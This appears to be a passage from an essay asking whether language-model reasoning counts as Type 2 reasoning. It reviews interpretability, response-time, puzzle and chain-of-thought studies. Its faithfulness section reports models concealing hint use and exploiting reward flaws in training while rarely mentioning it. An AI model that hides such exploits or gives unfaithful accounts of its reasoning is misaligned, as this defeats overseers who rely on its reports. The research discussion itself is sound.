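In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence that something similar had already developed in its Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) looked for activations that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

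J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

which measures how a small change in that layer's activations h_ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. They averaged over a thousand texts so as to find what an activation generally disposes a model to say and not just its effect in one context. This gave them a direction in the activations for each token. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

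In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

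The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations, so the researchers checked whether the rest mattered as much. On a larger set of 90 questions, swapping only the part of a concept inside the J-space changed the answer 61 percent of the time. Swapping the much larger part outside it changed the answer 28 percent of the time. That fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

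Some tasks didn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a well-known author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width without any numbers appearing in the J-space, though numbers did appear there when it had to report how many characters a line contained.

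This parallels the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 reasoning, because the same information can guide an automatic response or become available for flexible use, depending on the task. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active J-space directions, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but with the heaviest suppression it got almost none of the two-step questions right. Suppression harmed its performance on school maths much less when it wrote out its steps, apparently because the written steps partly replaced J-space as a store of information.

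The finding complicates the earlier argument that a single pass has no working memory. A pass still has a fixed number of layers, and a result can affect only later ones. But those layers seem to share a store of limited capacity, which flexible tasks need and many routine ones don't. The model can also keep a subject such as citrus fruit active in the J-space while it copies an unrelated sentence, though it may be retrieving the subject again from the instruction at each token rather than holding it as a person does.

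### How much like the brain's?

Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment on the work, and they responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They regard the work as a landmark because it provides a version of their theory with a testable mechanism. They find it most interesting that the workspace arose through training without anyone building it in. They suggest that a workspace may be a general solution that both brains and machines reach when they have to reason in steps and reuse intermediate results.

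They also describe several differences between the brain and language models. In the brain, connections that loop back keep a thought active, while activity in a language model moves through the layers in one direction. Information also enters the brain's workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing change called ignition. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a blend of two country names, its early layers reflected the mixture and its middle layers settled on one country. Dehaene and Naccache find this encouraging but don't think it fully establishes ignition. The workspace's capacity may also differ. About 25 directions were active in the model at a time, though later analyses suggested these represented only about six coherent ideas.

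They see two ways a model might partly make up for the missing loops. First, its layers carry out successive steps, much as a recurrent network does over time. When a model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the J-space in that order, from earlier to later layers. Second, the model reads its own output, which creates a loop for as long as it keeps writing.

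Suggestions from Dehaene and Naccache inspired another experiment, on control. The model read a description that implied France without naming it, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Suppressing the concept of France in the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to say "France" when that was the right answer, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different country. People likewise need more control to hold back an obvious answer than to give it.

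These findings call for caution because Anthropic studied its own models and the method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. The method also doesn't show how the model links concepts, so it might show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active but not how they are related. The researchers don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and that part of the mechanism matters most for control.

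If the finding holds up, engineers may not need to add a workspace to a large language model. The base model the researchers examined already had one, so it didn't depend on the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The model still needs written text, latent steps or a loop to take an unlimited number of steps, and it needs a way to choose which step would be useful next. Reinforcement learning seems to improve that choice without any new component, whereas SOFAI and Tree of Thoughts leave much of it to a program that people wrote.

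## Whether the result counts as Type 2 reasoning

Reasoning models can store intermediate results, and training has taught them something about which step to take next. Premise 5 is the further claim that what such a model does is Type 2 reasoning and not merely a likeness of it. High test scores can't settle this, because a model might get its answers from memory or from a single quick pass and write the steps for show. Six criteria break the question into parts that experimenters can test more or less separately:

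1. Dependence on a workspace: on some tasks, the model does worse without its store of intermediate results.
2. Decoupled supposition: it can reason about an imagined situation without mixing in facts that don't belong there.
3. Control: it starts, redirects and stops its reasoning at sensible points.
4. Effort that follows difficulty: it does more work on harder problems.
5. Correction: it can override a tempting wrong answer.
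6. Causation: the steps it writes help to produce its answer.

The workspace and decoupling tests come from Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2 processing. Control, effort and correction often accompany Type 2 processing in people, but not reliably. For example, people seldom correct a wrong first answer. Causation matters because a model could pass some of the other tests even if the convincing steps it wrote had no effect on its answer.

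Language models clearly meet the workspace criterion on some tasks. Small transformers could follow rearrangements of five objects only when they wrote down each arrangement and read it back. Claude lost nearly all its ability to answer two-step questions when researchers heavily suppressed its J-space.

### Effort and response times

People take longer over harder problems. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models do something similar by comparing people's response times with the number of tokens in a model's chain of thought. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because running time depends on hardware. They used seven kinds of problem, which are described in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took the least effort and puzzles with coloured grids took the most,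 for both people and models.

In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and people's response times within each kind of problem averaged r = 0.57 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. An r of 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 would be none, and 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in response times. Across the seven kinds of problem, r was 0.97, but that figure is based on only seven points.

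Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether the extra tokens affect accuracy. On six of the tasks, they varied the length of the chain of thought produced by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and in one condition removed it entirely. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six. They suspect that the model had learned to write more about difficult problems because its training data paired such problems with long solutions.

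*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier result that this explanation does not easily explain. Models trained to imitate a reasoning model's chains matched people's response times much less closely than the models they imitated (0.34 compared with 0.64). If long examples were enough to produce the match, imitation should have preserved it.

Hu and Wang also ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort and found that they matched people almost equally well at each level. This support is weaker than it seems, because the effort setting barely changed the length of the models' reasoning chains on arithmetic. Their comparisons between easier and harder groups of sums are more informative. The models wrote more about the harder group, such as sums that required carrying, in 47 of 48 comparisons. Vankov and colleagues had found little difference between one-digit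 and two-digit sums, but they used only 12 problems.

A model might still write more on a hard sum or syllogism because it recognises the problem's outward form, without doing any more reasoning. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore chose problems whose form gives little sign of how hard they are. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. Arthur gave 160 such problems to eight models and divided them among 120 people. Arthur found that, after allowing for the length of the text, every model's token count correlated with the time people took, with coefficients between 0.20 and 0.55.

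DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest correlation of the eight models. It was the only one that isn't a reasoning model, and Arthur had asked it to think step by step. But R1's correlation of 0.33 was not significantly higher, so the match with people may come more from writing out steps than from reinforcement learning.

So effort roughly follows difficulty. But a person who spends ten seconds on a sum usually needs most of that time, while GPT-OSS-120B often didn't need its chain of thought. Whether a model needs extended reasoning depends on the task. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models gather uncertain evidence and then make a decision. Extended reasoning was the main thing that separated strong models from weak ones on that task.

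### When deliberation does harm

People do worse at some tasks when they deliberate. Describing a face in words can make it harder to recognise later, and looking for explicit rules can make people worse at judging which strings of letters fit a hidden pattern. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on such tasks. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites their finding that the reasoning model o1-preview was up to 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o. These are different models, so o1-preview's chain of thought may not explain the whole gap.

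This result doesn't count against premise 5, because deliberation also harms people's performance on the same kinds of task. It is relevant to control, though, because a reasoner with good control would answer such questions quickly.

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to separate the two styles by training. They collected 2,000 questions based on ten well-known mental shortcuts, each with an intuitive answer and an analytical one. They then trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer one kind of answer or the other. These are some of the results:

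| Test | Trained on intuitive answers | Before this training | Trained on analytical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems with one equation | 77.2% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| Addition and subtraction problems | 80.8% | 82.5% | 89.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions that combine facts | 68.2% | 67.6% | 60.9% |
| Judging whether statements make sense | 80.0% | 79.0% | 76.4% |

Analytical training helped with arithmetic and hurt performance on everyday knowledge. But the intuitive and analytical models differ more in style than in type of reasoning. Ziabari and colleagues made the intuitive and analytical example answers equally long, at just over 80 tokens each, so even the "intuitive" model learned from answers that took many forward passes to write.

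They also had a program choose between the two models' answers according to how uncertain each model had been while writing, and this combination did better on nearly all the tests. De Neys also thinks uncertainty determines when people deliberate. However, the program has to wait for both models to answer before choosing, and De Neys objects to this same inefficiency in the parallel model of human reasoning.

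### Stopping too late or too soon

In commercial systems, the user or a router often decides whether to deliberate, rather than the reasoning model itself. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, GPT-5 routes each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning one, and OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting that runs from "none" to "max". Deciding whether to deliberate is part of the work that Stanovich assigns to the reflective level.

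A model that starts reasoning may continue for too long. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people believe, including what one person thinks another believes. These questions require a model to keep a character's false belief separate from the facts, which is a form of decoupling. Models did better when a program cut off the chain of thought at a fixed length and forced an answer than when they stopped by themselves. On one test, the best limit was 1,000 tokens for a smaller Qwen model and 2,000 for a larger one. No single limit would suit every model and question, so the model itself would have to judge when to stop.

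Models can also give up a line of thought too early. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), Yue Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models often began a promising approach and then dropped it for another. The researchers improved accuracy without further training by making the models less likely to produce words that signal a change of approach.

People make both mistakes too, and they are still capable of Type 2 reasoning, so poor control doesn't disqualify a model. But people can usually notice when they are getting nowhere. The training described earlier rewards a model's whole attempt, so the model learns only indirectly when a particular line of thought is worth continuing.

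### Resisting a tempting answer

Reflection tests such as the bat-and-ball problem are no longer a good way to tell whether a model corrects a wrong first answer. The GPT-4 version of ChatGPT already got nearly all of them right when Hagendorff and colleagues tested it in 2023. A reasoning model that does as well may have had the right answer from the start, as most people who solve these problems do. To detect correction, an experimenter would have to use new problems that still lead the model to a wrong first answer, and record its immediate answer before letting it reason.

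Arthur's experiment gives some idea of how models handle tempting wrong answers, because the designers of his problems had selected pairs of explanations that were hard to tell apart. People chose correctly 82.5 percent of the time on the problems R1 got right, but only 47.8 percent of the time on those it got wrong, slightly worse than chance. Whatever misled people apparently misled R1 too, despite its long chain of thought.

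Wrong hints can also mislead models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Depending on the model, 20 to 45 percent of hinted runs switched to the suggested answer. Deferring to a professor can be sensible, so not all of these switches are failures of reasoning. But they show that even with a long chain of thought, a model often gives up an answer it could reach without help.

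### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A model's written steps can fail to explain its answer, either because the model didn't use them or because it used them but left out something else that influenced the answer.

To test whether models use their reasoning steps, researchers have altered or removed them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier work in which models still reached correct answers after researchers cut their chains of thought short or inserted errors. The models may have ignored the steps, or they may have corrected the errors without writing the corrections down. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) skipped the chain of thought on a set of formal proofs and gave a model several attempts, which were checked automatically. This solved 36.4 percent of the problems, compared with 34.8 percent for one attempt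 with a chain of thought, and used about a quarter of the tokens. However, the model was still working in steps, because it wrote out its proofs.

These results fit the theorems about forward passes, which imply that a model needs computation beyond a single pass only when a chain of dependent operations is too long for its layers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied what models leave out of their chains of thought. They added hints to questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. In training environments where a model could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw, it usually learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

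Other studies give higher figures. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In Young's experiment, rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and R1 reached 74.8 percent. Young attributes the gap between his figure for R1 and Anthropic's to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Even for the same responses, two ways of judging gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 percent.

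Models acknowledged a hint 79.4 percent of the time when it came from "unauthorized access" to the answer key, but only 35.5 percent of the time when it said the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. By a rough keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so anyone who reads just the answer will miss most of the acknowledgments.

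### People's explanations of themselves

People also give mistaken accounts of their own reasoning. In Wason's card task, people tend to choose A and 3, the cards that the rule mentions. This choice is wrong for the original rule but right for the negative rule, "if there is an A on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other", because a card with an A and a 3 would break it.

In *Dual Processes in Reasoning?* (1975), Wason and Evans gave people both kinds of rule and asked them to explain their choices. With the negative rule, people chose correctly and often said they were trying to prove the rule false. With the positive rule, the same people made the matching choice again but said they were trying to prove the rule true. The simplest interpretation is that the words in the rule drew them to the cards, and they then came up with a reason that fit their choice.

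*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

If undisclosed influences ruled out Type 2 reasoning, they would rule it out in people too. Wason and Evans took their result as evidence for two kinds of process, one that produces a choice and one that produces a justification for it. A model that follows a hint and then writes a respectable argument for the same answer seems to do something similar.

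The comparison is limited because people in these experiments explained choices they had already made, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and is part of the input that produces it. It is closer to thinking aloud than to explaining a choice afterwards, so we might expect it to leave out less of the reasoning.

### Kambhampati's objection

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues object to calling this text "thought". Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer doesn't require the intermediate text to be true or relevant. They argue that the text sounds like human thinking because the base model learned from human writing, and that calling it thinking gives users too much confidence.

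Their group supports this with an experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small transformers to find paths through mazes, using examples that included a record of the search before each solution. They then trained other models on examples whose search records came from different mazes. These records were useless as reasoning about the maze in question, yet the models solved about as many mazes as the first group and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

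The experiment shows that intermediate text can help without meaning what it appears to mean. But the content can still matter. In the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, Llama gained from examples of checking and backtracking but not from placeholder text. In a functional sense, premise 5 requires that the tokens carry results that later passes use, not that they mean to the model what they mean to us.

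### The puzzle dispute

A model might reason well on familiar kinds of problem without having a general ability to reason. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple raised this doubt in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using puzzles whose difficulty they could increase in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

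On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which reasoning models failed, these models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped.

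Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus. He pointed out that long solutions exceed the limit on how many tokens a model can write, and that outputs sometimes included a note that the model was stopping for this reason. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models did well. He also noticed that Apple's river-crossing puzzles have no solution when there are six or more pairs of people and the boat holds three, yet Apple had marked models wrong for not solving them.

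The point about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but length explains only part of the failure. At about ten tokens a move, 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, far beyond the limit of 64,000. Ten disks would take only about 10,000, yet the models were already failing at that size. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also went wrong after about four moves of a river-crossing puzzle that can be solved in 11.

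A score can collapse suddenly, however, without a sudden loss of ability. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time, it will solve the five-disk puzzle in 97 percent of attempts, the ten-disk puzzle in 36 percent and the 15-disk puzzle practically never. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to complete all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk puzzle. Their program gave a model the strategy and the current position, asked for one move and used repeated votes to catch mistakes. This is a pure example of the composition claim, because it combined quick steps with an external memory, but people supplied all the control.

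The models in Apple's study have had several successors, so the points at which they failed are weak evidence of where the models of 2026 fail. But later work, including the 2026 tests on questions about belief, supports the study's finding that models don't reliably control how long they reason.

### Sotala's case for a missing ingredient

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (April 2025), Sotala argued that language models lacked something important. He argued this even though he thinks that Type 2 reasoning consists largely of Type 1 operations, which might seem a reason for optimism about the models.

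Sotala gave several models a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares and asked for the shortest solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved a piece to a square it already occupied and lost track of others, even though its chain of thought included a statement that it had double-checked the answer. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution as the shortest, when 15 moves are enough. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to approach such puzzles in general, it named a suitable method and then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. The model had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it until a question prompted it to.

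Other failures came up when Sotala and Claude wrote fiction together. Fiction is a natural test of decoupling because the writer has to keep reasoning from imagined premises. In a world where most people were hundreds of years old, Claude kept giving a teenage character decades or centuries of experience. In another story, it had two federal agents pose as health inspectors to enter a hospital they already had the legal authority to enter. Claude could correct such mistakes as soon as Sotala pointed them out. He thinks models fall back on stock patterns without checking whether they fit. This is similar to how people's beliefs interfere with their logical reasoning.

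Sotala accepted that developers could easily train models to avoid each of these errors, but argued that, after so much other training, models shouldn't have needed it. He therefore said that later success on the same tasks would provide "zero evidence" of general ability. That is a fair warning about published tests, but it makes his claim hard to refute, since only results on new, unpublished tasks could count.

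He was at first about 70 percent confident that reasoning models wouldn't make a difference. During the discussion, he noticed that he had just told himself to consider the question from the opposite angle, and that a model could learn to prompt itself in the same way. For example, it might routinely check whether anything it had written contradicted what came before. He lowered his confidence to 30 percent at most. This kind of self-prompting is very close to Frankish's account of deliberation. Someone can accept the composition claim and still find something missing, because a model may have all the operations but lack the habit of prompting itself with the right question.

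Readers soon reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini could solve the sliding puzzle, in at least two cases by writing a search program. Another reader tried to solve it using only text and repeatedly lost track of the pieces before solving it, so part of the difficulty comes from working in text. Progress was uneven, though. In chess, o4-mini was checkmated within six moves, while the older GPT-4o played 24 fairly good moves before it began referring to pieces that weren't on the board.

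These anecdotes are too old to be evidence of what models get wrong in 2026. The broader worry about generalisation remains, since *Exstill* cites a 2025 finding that models trained to reason on general tasks get worse at financial problems. But to some extent people also reason only where training has prepared them. Students, for example, regularly fail to apply a familiar method to a reworded problem.

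### Function, intention and consciousness

Taken one at a time, the criteria give a mixed verdict on current reasoning models:

| Criterion | Verdict | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a workspace | Met | Models can do many tasks without written steps |
| Decoupled supposition | Partly met | Stock patterns can leak into the imagined situation |
| Control | Partly met | Users often set the effort, and models stop too late or change course too soon |
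| Effort that follows difficulty | Roughly met | The extra tokens often make no difference to the answer |
| Correction | Unclear | The usual tests no longer tempt models, and few experiments record a first answer |
| Causation | Met on problems that need many steps | The text may omit other influences |

If Type 2 reasoning is defined by its function, this is enough to say that reasoning models do some of it. They do it most clearly on long problems with checkable answers, though their reasoning is often less well controlled than a careful person's. Evans and Stanovich's definition is functional because it does not require consciousness.

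Other definitions are stricter. Nadurak distinguishes Type 2 from Type 1 reasoning by conscious control, so on his view premise 5 depends on whether a language model is conscious, which comparing tokens with response times cannot answer. Frankish requires intentional acts, and Buckner doubts that a model trained only to predict text has goals stable enough for them.

Intention may be easier to investigate than consciousness, since it has effects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before beginning its line of verse, the rhyme was a small plan that guided a short action. To meet Frankish's standard, a model would need goals that guide a whole course of reasoning in the same way. Experimenters could look for such goals by changing a suspected goal partway through a problem and checking whether the later steps change to serve the new one.
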